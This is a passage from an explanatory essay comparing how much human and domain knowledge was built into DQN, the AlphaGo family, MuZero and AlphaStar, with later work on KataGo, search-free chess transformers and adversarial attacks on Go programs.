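The training code gave the agent a summary of a strategy from a human game, which Vinyals and colleagues call the statistic *z*. It lists the first 20 units and buildings that the person made, in order, and records which units, buildings, effects and upgrades appeared during the game. In some training games, the agent received extra reward for following *z*. The code compared the two build orders by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other. If the human order began "worker, worker, barracks" and the agent built "worker, barracks, worker", the count would be 2. For the rest of *z*, the code counted the items present in one game but not in the other. Each type of extra reward was active a quarter of the time. In other training games, the agent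 received no *z* and could choose its own strategy. It also received no *z* in its matches against people.

Training also penalized an agent for departing from the policy learned by imitating people. At each step, the training code compared the agent's action probabilities with those of the network trained only by imitation. The penalty was zero if they were identical and grew as they diverged. An agent could still abandon a human habit, but only if doing so won enough extra games to outweigh the penalty.

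Vinyals and colleagues explain why they needed this with the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. To discover that aircraft can be better, it would have to construct the right buildings in the right order, produce the aircraft and then control them well. If it gets any part of this wrong, it loses more often than before, so reinforcement learning discourages the attempt. Random exploration would almost never complete the whole sequence over thousands of steps. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the post that accompanied the *Nature* paper in October, says there was "almost no chance" of success without "some prior knowledge".

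The paper describes nearly all of AlphaStar's methods as general-purpose, with two qualifications. Imitation works only where many human demonstrations exist, and choosing what to record in *z* "required domain knowledge", since somebody had to know that opening build orders summarize a StarCraft strategy well. One could add a third qualification, the content of the interface. Choosing an action piece by piece is a general method, but the several hundred types of action and the labels on every object are specific to StarCraft.

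### The league

Ordinary self-play works badly in a game that resembles rock-paper-scissors. An agent that favours rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, and with each switch it forgets how to beat earlier strategies. An older remedy, *fictitious self-play*, has the agent practise against all its earlier versions equally often. This wastes many games on opponents the agent already beats every time.

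DeepMind instead trained AlphaStar in a *league* of 12 agents, all of which started from imitation of human players. The training code regularly saved a frozen copy of each agent as a permanent opponent, and the league produced almost 900 of these copies. The agents had different roles:

- Three **main agents**, one for each race, learned to beat everyone. They played 35 per cent of their games as ordinary self-play and 50 per cent against frozen copies from the whole league. The remaining 15 per cent were against opponents that exposed a weakness, such as old versions that they could no longer beat.
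- Three **main exploiters** played only to find weaknesses in the main agents. The code saved a copy once an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70 per cent of games, or after a time limit. It then reset the exploiter to the imitation network, to look for another weakness.
- Six **league exploiters** searched for strategies that no player in the league could beat. Each time the code saved a copy of one, there was a 25 per cent chance that it also reset the agent.

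Because the resets returned the exploiters to imitated human play, human games influenced the league until the end of training.

The code chose frozen opponents according to how difficult they were. If the agent beats an opponent with probability x, that opponent's weight is

weight = (1 − x)ᵖ

where p sets how strongly the rule favours difficult opponents. An opponent's share of the games is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The table works this out for three opponents with p = 2, so that the weights add up to 0.90. The last column uses an alternative weight, x(1 − x), which the designers used for main exploiters and for main agents that were struggling.

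| Agent's win rate, x | (1 − x)² | Share of games | Share with x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 28% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 71% | 32% |

The main rule concentrates on opponents that usually beat the agent, so the agent cannot make up for one bad matchup by winning easily elsewhere and has to learn to beat everyone. The alternative rule favours opponents of about the agent's own strength, because an agent that nearly always loses learns little about which of its actions were good.

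The 2020 survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* describes the league as producing a *curriculum*, a sequence of training tasks suited to what the learner can already do. The agents discovered the strategies for themselves, but people designed the roles, the proportions and the rules for resets. None of these design choices refer to StarCraft, and they could be used in any competitive game.

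In smaller experiments, main agents alone reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Ordinary self-play reached 1,519, close to the 1,540 from the mixed method used for main agents, but it caused much more forgetting. On average over training, an agent from ordinary self-play won 46 per cent of games against the past version that beat it most often, compared with 71 per cent for an agent trained with the mixed method.

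### How well AlphaStar played

The league trained for 44 days, with each agent using 32 of Google's specialised chips. DeepMind then had the three main agents play under anonymous accounts on Battle.net, the online service where people play ranked StarCraft games. Blizzard's ratings work much like Elo ratings.

| Race | Rating | Games won in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 |
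| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 |

All three ratings were at Grandmaster level, the highest of Blizzard's seven leagues, and above those of 99.8 per cent of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. The networks that had only imitated people had an average rating of 3,699, above 84 per cent of players. Much of AlphaStar's improvement from a random network to an expert therefore happened before it played any training games.

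AlphaStar went beyond the play it had imitated. Diego Schwimer, a professional player who advised the project, described its strategies and style as "entirely its own". The anonymous games fairly tested its strength against opponents who did not know what they were facing, but not against someone who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses. Komincz wrote that he could still see some weaknesses.

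### What the human games contributed

Vinyals and colleagues measured the contribution of human data by training agents that used progressively more of it. The table also includes three simple programs for comparison.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| A program that never acts | 0 |
| **Reinforcement learning without human data** | **149** |
| "Very easy" built-in opponent | 418 |
| "Elite" built-in opponent | 603 |
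| **Imitation only** | **936** |
| **Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation** | **1,020** |
| **The same, with the penalty for departing from imitation** | **1,400** |
| **The same, with the penalty and *z*** | **1,540** |

Without human data, the agent was weaker than the easiest built-in opponent. This is the reverse of the result in Go, where AlphaGo Zero overtook an imitation network within 24 hours. Reinforcement learning that started from the imitation agent scored only 84 points above it, and adding the penalty gained another 380. Starting from imitation was not enough because agents needed to keep exploring human strategies while they learned to win.

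The experiment was much smaller than AlphaStar's full training. It used one map, only Protoss players, and main agents without exploiters, and each agent trained for at most 10¹⁰ reinforcement learning steps. At the speed reported for the full system, that is a little over two days of training, compared with 44 days for AlphaStar. Learning without human data was very slow in this experiment, but the runs were too short to show how strong such agents would eventually have become. The team also added the uses of human data in a fixed order, so it is unknown what the penalty or *z* would have contributed alone.

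The ratings came from games against test opponents that had themselves trained with human data, some of them on human strategies the team had picked by hand. This could put an agent with an unfamiliar style at a disadvantage, but it is unlikely to explain a rating of 149, since the built-in opponents faced the same test and did better.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, which plays the team-based battle game Dota 2, faced similar difficulties but had different help from its designers. It trained by self-play and beat a professional team and 99.4 per cent of the people it played online. Vinyals and colleagues point out that its designers handcrafted its rewards, simplified some of the rules and allowed only some of the game's characters. The designers also wrote fixed code for certain parts of play and did not restrict the program to a camera view. AlphaStar played the full game, but it too had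 rewards beyond winning, which came from human build orders.

### Later agents and what replaced human games

No published StarCraft II agent appears to have reached Grandmaster level without training on human games. The closest successors kept AlphaStar's approach. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an agent that also combined imitation learning with league training, which ran for 57 days. The agent played Zerg in three series against Grandmaster players, winning 11 games and losing one.

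Other researchers used less human data and accepted weaker play. The agent in *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) learned from about 18,000 human games, less than a fiftieth of AlphaStar's total, and trained for about ten days on a single computer. It played one race on one map. Its developers describe its performance only as "non-trivial", although reinforcement learning improved it significantly after imitation.

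*Pluto* uses one network, trained by self-play, to control all three races in the original StarCraft, without any scripted play. Self-play does not rule out an earlier stage of imitation, which AlphaGo and AlphaStar both had.

An agent for Warcraft III, another of Blizzard's real-time strategy games, is a clearer case of learning without human games. *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* (Voss, 2026) reports that the agent, which the Reddit user ToraxXx presented in October 2026, trained on one desktop computer without human games or scripted strategies. It wins 90 per cent of its games against the "insane" built-in opponent, which sees the whole map and collects resources at twice the normal rate.

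The Warcraft agent, like AlphaStar, receives positions, health and other facts about units as numbers instead of pixels. During training, the code kept adjusting the built-in opponent's income so that the agent won about half the time. The x(1 − x) rule in AlphaStar's league has the same purpose, but people wrote the Warcraft agent's opponent, so the agent still gets some human knowledge of the game from it. Beating built-in software is also a lower standard than reaching Grandmaster level. AlphaStar's imitation network beat StarCraft II's Elite opponent in 96 per cent of Protoss games but ranked far below the best human players. Even so, the Warcraft agent shows that a well-adjusted opponent can get learning started in a game of this type, whereas AlphaStar's agent without human data could not match a "very easy" opponent.

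Hidden information alone does not make training on human games necessary. In the board game Stratego, players cannot see the ranks of their opponent's pieces. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, trained a Stratego program, Ataraxos, for a few thousand dollars. According to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), it learned from 163 million games against itself. During a match, a second network estimates what the hidden pieces are, and the program searches through likely situations. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss, as recorded in *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*. Stratego players take turns moving one piece, so a beginner does not have to complete a long construction sequence before a strategy starts to work. Ataraxos also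 used search, unlike AlphaStar.

Agents based on language models use general knowledge from text, and often handwritten code, instead of StarCraft replays. In TextStarCraft II, a widely used test environment, the language model makes only large-scale decisions, while scripts control all the units, as *RTSGameBench* (2026) explains. These agents still play at the level of the built-in opponents. EpicStar, in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026), won 65 per cent of its games in one set of matches against mid-level built-in opponents. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) adds a second model, trained to predict how the game will develop. With the larger of two language models, this raised win rates by 15 to 30 percentage points against three levels of built-in opponent.

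Language models can also write a program to play StarCraft instead of playing the game directly. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave each model an hour to write one for the original StarCraft, without internet access. Each model received the source code of three demonstration programs, a combat simulator, a tool for analysing maps and a skeleton program that could only gather resources. It could also run practice games against human-written programs. The programs written by the best model, GPT-6 Astra, won 7 per cent of their games against three of the strongest human-written programs.

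## Which system started with the most built in?

Marcus compared the Atari system with the AlphaGo family in January 2018, before MuZero or AlphaStar existed. He wrote that the Atari system came closer to a blank slate "in at least four ways":

1. It had no preprogrammed game rules.
2. It had no game-specific representations beyond the pixels, the score and the joystick actions.
3. It had no game-specific *data augmentation*, which means extra training examples made by using facts about the game, such as rotated Go boards.
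4. It had no tree search, which he considered the most important difference.

The claim about rules is correct, apart from the small hint that DQN got from the life count in training.

The claim about representations mostly holds. The 2013 version of DQN did crop each picture to a square that roughly covered the playing area, but only because the image-processing software required square pictures.

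AlphaGo Zero's plain-looking input contains prior knowledge by the standard DeepMind had earlier applied to rival Atari programs, and so does AlphaZero's. Mnih and colleagues had objected that the rival programs used "significant prior knowledge" when they came close to labelling the objects on the screen. AlphaGo Zero received a separate map for each colour of stone, and AlphaZero received one for each type of chess piece on each side.

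The claim about data augmentation applies to AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, which were trained with rotations and reflections of the board, but not to DQN or AlphaZero. Marcus noticed that the chess experiments didn't use rotations and reflections, and he presumed that DeepMind's staff had used their knowledge of each game to decide where to include them. In fact, AlphaZero didn't use them even in Go, where they would have been valid.

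DQN also had no tree search. Tree search requires working out where each move leads, and the AlphaGo family used the rules of the game to do this, so counting search and rules separately partly counts the same difference twice.

The list leaves out human games. Only the first AlphaGo learned from them, and this largest difference between the three AlphaGo programs is easy to miss when they share one name. The list also leaves out the reward. DQN had more built in there, because its designers clipped and discounted the game score, while the AlphaGo programs trained on the real aim of winning. Marcus was right that DQN started with less in most other respects.

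### The six systems side by side

Every system trained on software that enforced the rules of its game, so the column on rules shows whether the agent could also use those rules to look ahead.

| System | Rules or simulator | Input format | Action format | Reward | Network structure | Search | Human data | Training curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Emulator, for practice only | Four greyscale screens | 4 to 18 joystick actions | Score changes, clipped | Convolutional | None | None | None |
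| AlphaGo | Rules, for practice and search | 48 planes, many handcrafted | Points on the board | Win or loss | Convolutional, with separate policy and value networks | Tree search with rollouts | 160,000 games | Imitation, then self-play against earlier versions |
| AlphaGo Zero | Rules, for practice and search | 17 planes | Points on the board, or pass | Win or loss | Residual convolutional | Tree search | None | Self-play by the best version so far |
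| AlphaZero | Rules, for practice and search | 17 to 362 planes | 362 to 11,259 outputs | Win, draw or loss | Residual convolutional | Tree search | None | Self-play by the latest version |
| MuZero | Rules or emulator, for practice; legal moves in the current position | Board planes, or 32 colour screens | Board moves or joystick actions | Game result or score | Residual convolutional, with a learned model | Tree search inside the learned model | None | Self-play; on Atari, ordinary play |
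| AlphaStar | Game software, for practice only | List of up to 512 objects, and a map | What, when, who and where | Win, draw or loss, plus rewards for following human strategies | Transformer, recurrent memory, pointer network | None | 971,000 games | Imitation, then a league of 12 agents |

One system clearly has less built in than another if it has less, or the same amount, in every column. AlphaGo Zero has less than AlphaGo in this sense, and DQN has less than AlphaStar in nearly every column.

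Other pairs can't be ranked this way. AlphaStar depended on human games and had no search or rules to look ahead with, while AlphaGo Zero needed no human games but depended on search and the rules of Go. Ranking them would require deciding how to weigh human games against the rules. AlphaGo and AlphaStar are the two candidates for the most built in, and DQN is the best candidate for the least.

DeepMind's successive systems for Go, chess and shogi started with less and less human knowledge, but AlphaStar does not fit that trend. It was published only weeks before MuZero and used about six times as many human games as AlphaGo. Even so, DeepMind's systems are often described as a single sequence in which each starts with less knowledge than the last. *Knowledge-Integrated Informed AI for National Security* (Myne, Leahy and Soklaski, 2022), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, describes DeepMind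 as removing knowledge step by step from AlphaGo to MuZero, which it says learned its games "without any prior knowledge".

The description of MuZero is also too strong, because its network is convolutional, and Myne and colleagues themselves present the convolutional network as an early success of building knowledge into a learning system. They also say that MuZero learned the reward from scratch. MuZero learned to predict rewards, but the designers and the game's rules determined what earned one.

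### Do human games count as prior knowledge?

AlphaStar's place in any ranking depends heavily on whether the human games it trained on count as built in. By Marcus's definition of "innate", they don't, because the networks of AlphaGo and AlphaStar learned from human moves by gradient descent, the same procedure that later trained them on their own games. In his formula, human games would come under *e*, for experience. Similarly, what a person learns by studying the games of chess masters is not innate.

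AlphaStar's agents could already beat most human players before they played any training games. They got that skill by copying the games of players whom people had chosen, not through their own trial and error.

The effects of learning from human games also lasted. AlphaStar's interface allowed it to select any group of units anywhere on the map, and to aim more precisely than a person can at places outside the camera view. Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind report that it did not seem to exploit these advantages "because of the human prior", their term for what AlphaStar took from human games.

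Another reason to count human games as built in is that designers could otherwise keep knowledge off the list by turning it into data. AlphaGo received the outcome of every ladder as an input, which clearly counts as built in. DeepMind's programmers could instead have written a program that plays ladders perfectly, recorded a million of its games and trained the network to imitate them. The network would have received much the same knowledge from the same people, but a list that excluded training data would omit it.

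Much of this disagreement is about which point in training counts as the start. AlphaStar's network contained no information about strategy before it was trained to imitate human games, but it contained a great deal by the start of reinforcement learning. Because the agents learned this information from human games, in the terms used here it was prior knowledge for reinforcement learning but was not built in.

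AlphaStar's later training combined learned and built-in elements. The agents learned from data how people play, but designers built in a penalty for departing from human play and a reward for following human build orders.

### What would have to change for Othello?

Silver and colleagues listed AlphaGo Zero's domain knowledge by asking what someone would have to change for another game. Applying the same test to all six systems, with Othello as the new game, is one way to compare more precisely how much was built in.

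Othello is played on an 8 by 8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A player places a disc so that a straight line of the opponent's discs is trapped between it and another of the player's own, then flips the trapped discs. A player who cannot do this misses a turn. The game ends when neither player can move, and whoever has more discs wins.

To adapt AlphaGo Zero to Othello, a programmer would have to write the new rules and replace Tromp-Taylor scoring with a count of the discs. The limit of 722 moves could go, since placing 60 discs fills the board. The grid would shrink from 19 by 19 to 8 by 8, and the network would need 65 move outputs (64 squares and a pass) instead of 362.

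The symmetry code could stay for Othello, because rotating or reflecting an Othello position does not change its value. Symmetry is one of the four items on DeepMind's list, and a programmer adapting the system to chess would have to remove it. The amount of Go knowledge counted by this test in AlphaGo Zero therefore depends on the game to which the system is adapted.

To play Othello, AlphaZero would need the same new rules and encodings, plus a new setting for its exploration noise. Silver and colleagues set this to 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, in inverse proportion to the number of legal moves. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so the chess setting is roughly 10 divided by the number of moves. An Othello player typically has about ten legal moves, which suggests a setting near 1.

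The original AlphaGo would need much more work to play Othello. Its 12 planes for stones and recent moves could stay, but most of the other 36 describe liberties, captures and ladders. Of these, only the number of captured stones has an obvious counterpart, which is the number of discs a move would turn over. Somebody would also have to collect games by strong players and design a new rollout policy.

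MuZero's search would not need the rules of Othello, but programmers would still have to write them, because the software that runs the practice games has to list the legal moves, turn over the discs and determine the winner. For a new board game, MuZero therefore saves its programmers little work, even though its search receives less information than AlphaZero's. *MiniZero*, a study that Guei and colleagues cite, compares the two methods on Go, Othello and Atari games.

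If AlphaStar were adapted to play Othello, it would keep its general learning methods and lose most of the rest. A list of squares would replace the list of units, and a single type of action would replace several hundred. AlphaStar would no longer need to choose which units should act or when. DeepMind would need a large collection of human Othello games, and somebody who understood Othello would have to decide what the strategy summary *z* should record, perhaps the opening moves. The league could stay, but with one main agent instead of three, because Othello has no races.

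DQN would need the fewest changes to play Othello. Atari sold an Othello cartridge for the 2600, so the system could learn from the screen as usual. A programmer would have to supply only the number of joystick actions and the functions that read the score and detect the end of the game. This supports Marcus, but DQN would need so little largely because the cartridge's programmers had already turned Othello into screen images and joystick moves. They also wrote the opponent, and DQN might stop improving once it could beat that program. For self-play, somebody would have to add code that lets the agent play both sides.

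Anyone with the code can carry out the test, but it counts items without measuring their size. The rules of chess, with castling, promotion and several kinds of draw, count as one item, and so do the much simpler rules of Othello. The test also leaves out whatever the old and new games have in common. Tree search, which Marcus thought mattered most, does not count when a system is adapted from Go to Othello. It would count if AlphaGo Zero were adapted from Go to StarCraft II, because its search could not handle hidden units and 10²⁶ possible actions.

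### Can anyone measure prior knowledge in bits?

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, proposed a measure that does take size into account. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which also introduced the ARC reasoning tests, argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can "buy" skill with enough prior knowledge or training data. A fair comparison would have to measure both. Chollet defined a system's *priors* for a task as the share of a solution that the system already contains before training:

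priors = [ H(solution) − H(solution | starting system) ] / H(solution)

The solution is the shortest program that performs the task at a chosen level of skill. Its length in bits is its *algorithmic complexity*, H. H(solution | starting system) is the number of bits still needed to write that program when any part of the starting system can be reused.

Suppose the shortest program that plays a certain game well enough is 1,000 bits long, but only 400 bits long if it can use the starting system. The system's priors are then (1,000 − 400) / 1,000 = 0.6. A system with nothing useful built in would score 0, and one with a full solution built in would score 1.

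Unlike a list of parts, this definition counts only relevant information, so a huge library of chess openings would add almost nothing to a system's priors for Go. It also measures rules, network designs and trained weights on the same scale.

Chollet's full measure of intelligence divides by the sum of priors and experience, so a system that needs less of either to reach the same skill scores higher. Human games therefore count against a system whether they are classed as priors or experience. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, questions whether intelligence in the everyday sense is just efficiency in acquiring skills, though it accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. The definition of priors does not depend on the answer.

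Nobody can calculate priors for DeepMind's systems, however. Mathematicians have proved that no procedure can find the shortest program in every case. Any working program sets an upper limit on the shortest length, but that limit may be far too high. AlphaStar, for example, needs 55 million weights to play. At 32 bits each, they take up about 1.8 billion bits, so a Grandmaster-level program of roughly that length exists, but the shortest one could be a tiny fraction of the size. The formula also subtracts one unknown length from another, so with only an upper limit for each, the result could be too high or too low.

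Even a perfect calculation would give odd results for board games, because algorithmic complexity ignores running time. A short program could contain the rules of Go and an instruction to try every continuation to the end of the game. Given enough time, it would play perfectly. AlphaGo Zero had the rules before training, so turning it into this program would take very few extra bits, and its priors would be close to 1. Yet at that point it played at random and still had to learn nearly all of its practical skill.

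For DQN, the answer would depend on whether the emulator counts as part of the system or part of the outside world. If it is part of the system, a short program could try every sequence of joystick actions, and DQN's priors would also be close to 1. Otherwise, they would be much lower.

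## Does building in more structure make a system stronger?

A list of what designers built into each system leaves open how much it helped. Marcus thought it had helped a good deal. His argument has three premises:

1. The Atari system could not, without changes, have learned to play Go at the highest level.
2. AlphaGo did play Go at that level.
3. AlphaGo had more innate structure than the Atari system.

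He inferred that AlphaGo owed part of its success to the added structure. He called the first premise a plausible assumption, because nobody had published the experiment. Since the experiment would have been easy to run, he suspected that DeepMind had tried it without success and not reported the result. He had no other evidence for this, and the suspicion remains unconfirmed. He saw it as an example of a wider problem in machine learning, where researchers try many designs and publish few.

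DQN would probably have failed at Go, but having less built-in structure than AlphaGo Zero need not be the reason. The two systems also used different amounts of computing. At about 150 moves a game and 1,600 simulations a move, AlphaGo Zero's three-day run involved more than a trillion simulations, while DQN made 50 million decisions in training on each Atari game. DQN corrected its estimates towards its own later estimates, while AlphaGo Zero learned from its search and from the final results of games. The games themselves were different too, and AlphaGo Zero played against itself, so its opponent improved as fast as it did. Any of these differences could have contributed to DQN's failure at Go.

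Building in more structure can still make a system stronger at a given game. In tests that held the game fixed, AlphaGo's rating fell whenever DeepMind removed the policy network, the value network or the rollouts. Those tests do not support Marcus's broader claim that AlphaGo illustrates "the power of building in the right stuff" unless someone specifies what the right stuff is, because a component that helps in one domain can do harm in another. Rotated boards helped AlphaGo Zero but would have misled AlphaZero in chess, and Hessel and colleagues found that DQN's Atari heuristics worked badly for controlling simulated bodies.

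### The Bitter Lesson and Brooks's reply

The best-known argument against building in knowledge is *The Bitter Lesson* by Sutton (2019), a leading researcher in reinforcement learning. He describes a pattern that recurred over 70 years of artificial intelligence research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Later, progress levels off or the built-in knowledge gets in the way. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which uses far more computing for search and learning.

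Sutton's first example is chess. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same course 20 years later. Sutton thinks researchers mistakenly treat computing power as constant. If it were, human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program, but much more computing power becomes available over slightly more than the length of a research project.

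AlphaZero seems to support both Marcus and Sutton because they classify its parts differently. Marcus counts tree search as innate structure, while Sutton counts it as one of the two general methods that make use of more computing. Sutton also grants that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term", so a program that learns faster with such knowledge is not evidence against his view. They disagree about what to build in. Sutton warns against building in simple ideas of space, objects or symmetries, but Marcus's list of ten candidates includes objects, locations and translational invariance, the principle that a pattern means the same wherever it appears.

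Sutton's example from computer vision fits his advice poorly. He praises modern networks for using only convolution and certain invariances, but convolution is itself a built-in assumption about space. The roboticist Rodney Brooks opened his reply, *A Better Lesson*, with this point a week later. People design convolutional networks to recognise an object anywhere in a picture. Brooks thought that making a network learn this as well would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

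Brooks argued that supposedly general methods move human ingenuity elsewhere rather than remove it. Instead of writing a program's rules, people design its network, plan its training and label its data. He called it "sleight of hand" to present this as success without humans. He also wanted researchers to count the total cost of a solution, including electricity and computing that only very large companies can afford.

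Several systems described earlier support his view. DeepMind carefully chose the roles and proportions in AlphaStar's league and tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings on preliminary runs. But some kinds of design work can be worth more than others. People designed the convolutional layer once and have used it for many problems, whereas code that reads ladders is useful only in Go.

### Three kinds of structure

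The dispute fails to distinguish between general methods, facts about a domain and human strategic knowledge. General methods, such as tree search and self-play, contain no information about any particular game. Facts about the domain, such as the rules, the symmetries and the shape of the board, are true regardless of who is playing. Human strategic knowledge, such as a record of expert games or a preferred opening, is about how to play well and can be wrong.

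Some components fall in between. The rules of Go define the liberties of a group of stones, but programmers count them for a network because players have found that the number matters.

To find out what each component contributes, an experimenter has to change only that component and keep the game, the training and the amount of computing the same. In DeepMind's match between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, three components differed at once, so the result can't isolate the effect of any one of them. The clearest evidence on individual components comes from outside DeepMind.

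### What Go knowledge saved KataGo

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, an open-source Go program built to learn with much less computing than AlphaZero. Like AlphaZero, KataGo learns from self-play alone. Its main run produced 4.2 million games in 19 days on at most 28 GPUs, using about 1.4 GPU-years of computing. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero, used about 74 GPU-years. KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo when both ran 1,600 simulations per move.

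Four of the main improvements would work in many other games:

- KataGo varies the length of its searches. The final result teaches the value function only one thing per game, so many quick games are best for it. The policy learns best from long searches. KataGo therefore ran 600 simulations on a quarter of its turns and 100 on the rest, and it trained only on the turns with long searches. (Both numbers rose later.) The average is 225 per turn, so the same computing produces about 2.7 times as many games as 600 on every turn would.
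- Forced simulations give unusual moves a proper trial. If a move turns out to be bad, KataGo removes the extra simulations from the training target, so that the network does not learn to play it.
- *Global pooling* calculates averages and maximums over the whole board and feeds them back into the network. A convolutional layer on its own combines information only from neighbouring points.
- The network also learns to predict the opponent's next move. KataGo never uses this prediction in play, but learning it improves the rest of the network.

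Two further improvements use knowledge of Go. First, the network predicts the final score and who will own each point on the board at the end of the game. If a player loses by five points after misjudging a corner worth 20, the ownership targets show where the mistake was, which the result alone does not. Second, the network receives liberties, ladders and areas that no attack can capture as inputs, and two small rules speed up the end of the game.

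Wu removed one improvement at a time and trained each version for about two days. The last column shows how much more training each version needed than the full program to reach the same rating.

| Removed | Type | Elo rating | Extra training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 1,329 | |
| Ownership and score predictions | Go | 1,139 | 65% |
| Global pooling | General | 1,153 | 60% |
| Go inputs and endgame rules | Go | 1,168 | 55% |
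| Varied search length | General | 1,242 | 37% |
| Prediction of the opponent's move | General | 1,255 | 30% |
| Forced simulations and their removal | General | 1,276 | 25% |

Multiplying the factors for the general methods gives 1.60 × 1.37 × 1.30 × 1.25 ≈ 3.6. The two methods that use knowledge of Go give 1.65 × 1.55 ≈ 2.6. Together, the two sets of methods account for a ninefold saving, well short of the fiftyfold difference from ELF OpenGo. Wu suspected that the short runs understated the benefits, and that differences in engineering explained some of the rest. Multiplying the factors is also valid only if the improvements work independently, which nobody tested.

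None of these additions is advice from strong players about which moves to choose. The ownership targets come from the way Go is scored, but Wu thought that whenever a result is the sum of several parts, a network should learn to predict the parts as well. The usefulness of the general methods also depends on the game, according to *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which tried several of KataGo's ideas in chess. For example, finishing more long Go games may require dividing up the computing differently than collecting more carefully searched chess positions does.

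### Chess without search

Marcus defended his emphasis on tree search by noting that DeepMind had been unable to succeed in complex board games without building it in. Six years later, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) described a DeepMind chess network that chooses its moves without searching. The network, a transformer with 270 million weights, estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and picks the move with the highest estimate.

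In fast games against people on the website Lichess, the network had a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs, its rating was only 2,299. The two groups may not be comparable, and programs may exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more effectively. The network also had help from the chess program Stockfish, which chose among the moves when several looked almost certain to win. Without this help, the network could drift between plans and not finish the game.

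The transformer learned from search even though it did not use any itself. Ruoss and colleagues took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move. The resulting 15.3 billion evaluations would have taken a single processor about 24 years. Stockfish calculates many moves ahead and judges positions with a small neural network, which learned from an earlier version of Stockfish that used human rules of thumb. The transformer therefore learned indirectly from human chess knowledge as well as from an enormous amount of search.

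The team also held a tournament among several programs, some of which played both with and without search. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source program based on AlphaZero.

| Program | Best rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| DeepMind's transformer | 2,299 | |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the labels | | 2,711 |

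A search of 400 simulations per move raised AlphaZero's rating by 478 points and Leela's by 440. The transformer was rated 412 points below the program used to train it. Removing the search lowered AlphaGo Zero's rating by much more, but the ratings come from different games and tournaments and are not directly comparable.

Leela's networks also learn from search, because their training follows AlphaZero's method, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) contrasts this with the transformer, which learned from a conventional chess engine. In both cases, a program with built-in tree search produced the training data. These networks can play chess very well without search, but search may still be necessary for learning to play that well.

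### A network designed for the geometry of chess

Convolution suits chess less well than Go, yet AlphaZero used it for both. In 2018 Marcus wrote that he would be astonished if DeepMind could match AlphaZero's results in similar training time without convolution or something that served the same function. Leela's developers have since replaced convolution with a design of their own.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares of the chessboard as a separate item. When the network updates its description of a square, it gives a weight to every other square. An added component, *geometric attention bias*, adjusts these weights based on the whole position. For a rook, it might raise the weights of squares that are a rook's move away. The designers built in a place to store relations between squares, but not how a rook moves.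 The network learned the relations in training.

To measure the effect of the geometric component, Monroe and colleagues trained small networks on the same collection of Leela's self-play games. The network with the component was 83 Elo points stronger than one that used a standard way of encoding positions. A smaller version matched the standard network with about 60 per cent of its weights and computation. In the full Leela program, which uses search, a large network of the new design was more than 100 points stronger than a convolutional network of about the same size.

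These results are awkward for both sides of the dispute. The geometric transformer was stronger than both a standard transformer, which assumes less about the board, and a convolutional network, which rigidly assumes that the same local patterns matter everywhere. It had a built-in format suited to chess but learned the content. Marcus would call this innate representational structure, while Sutton could point out that the network discovered the useful relations itself.

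### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

A program with a high rating usually wins, but it may still have serious weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program, the *adversary*, solely to beat it. The adversary learned in much the same way as AlphaZero, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. Its search also used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against older, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones when it won often enough.

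The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked almost every time against KataGo's network without search. The team then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Another adversary, trained against the improved version of KataGo, found a more serious weakness. It lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

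This adversary won 97 per cent of its games against the ordinary KataGo when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than any human. With 10 million simulations per move, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of games. Training the adversary took 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. Yet the adversary was a poor Go player and lost to amateurs.

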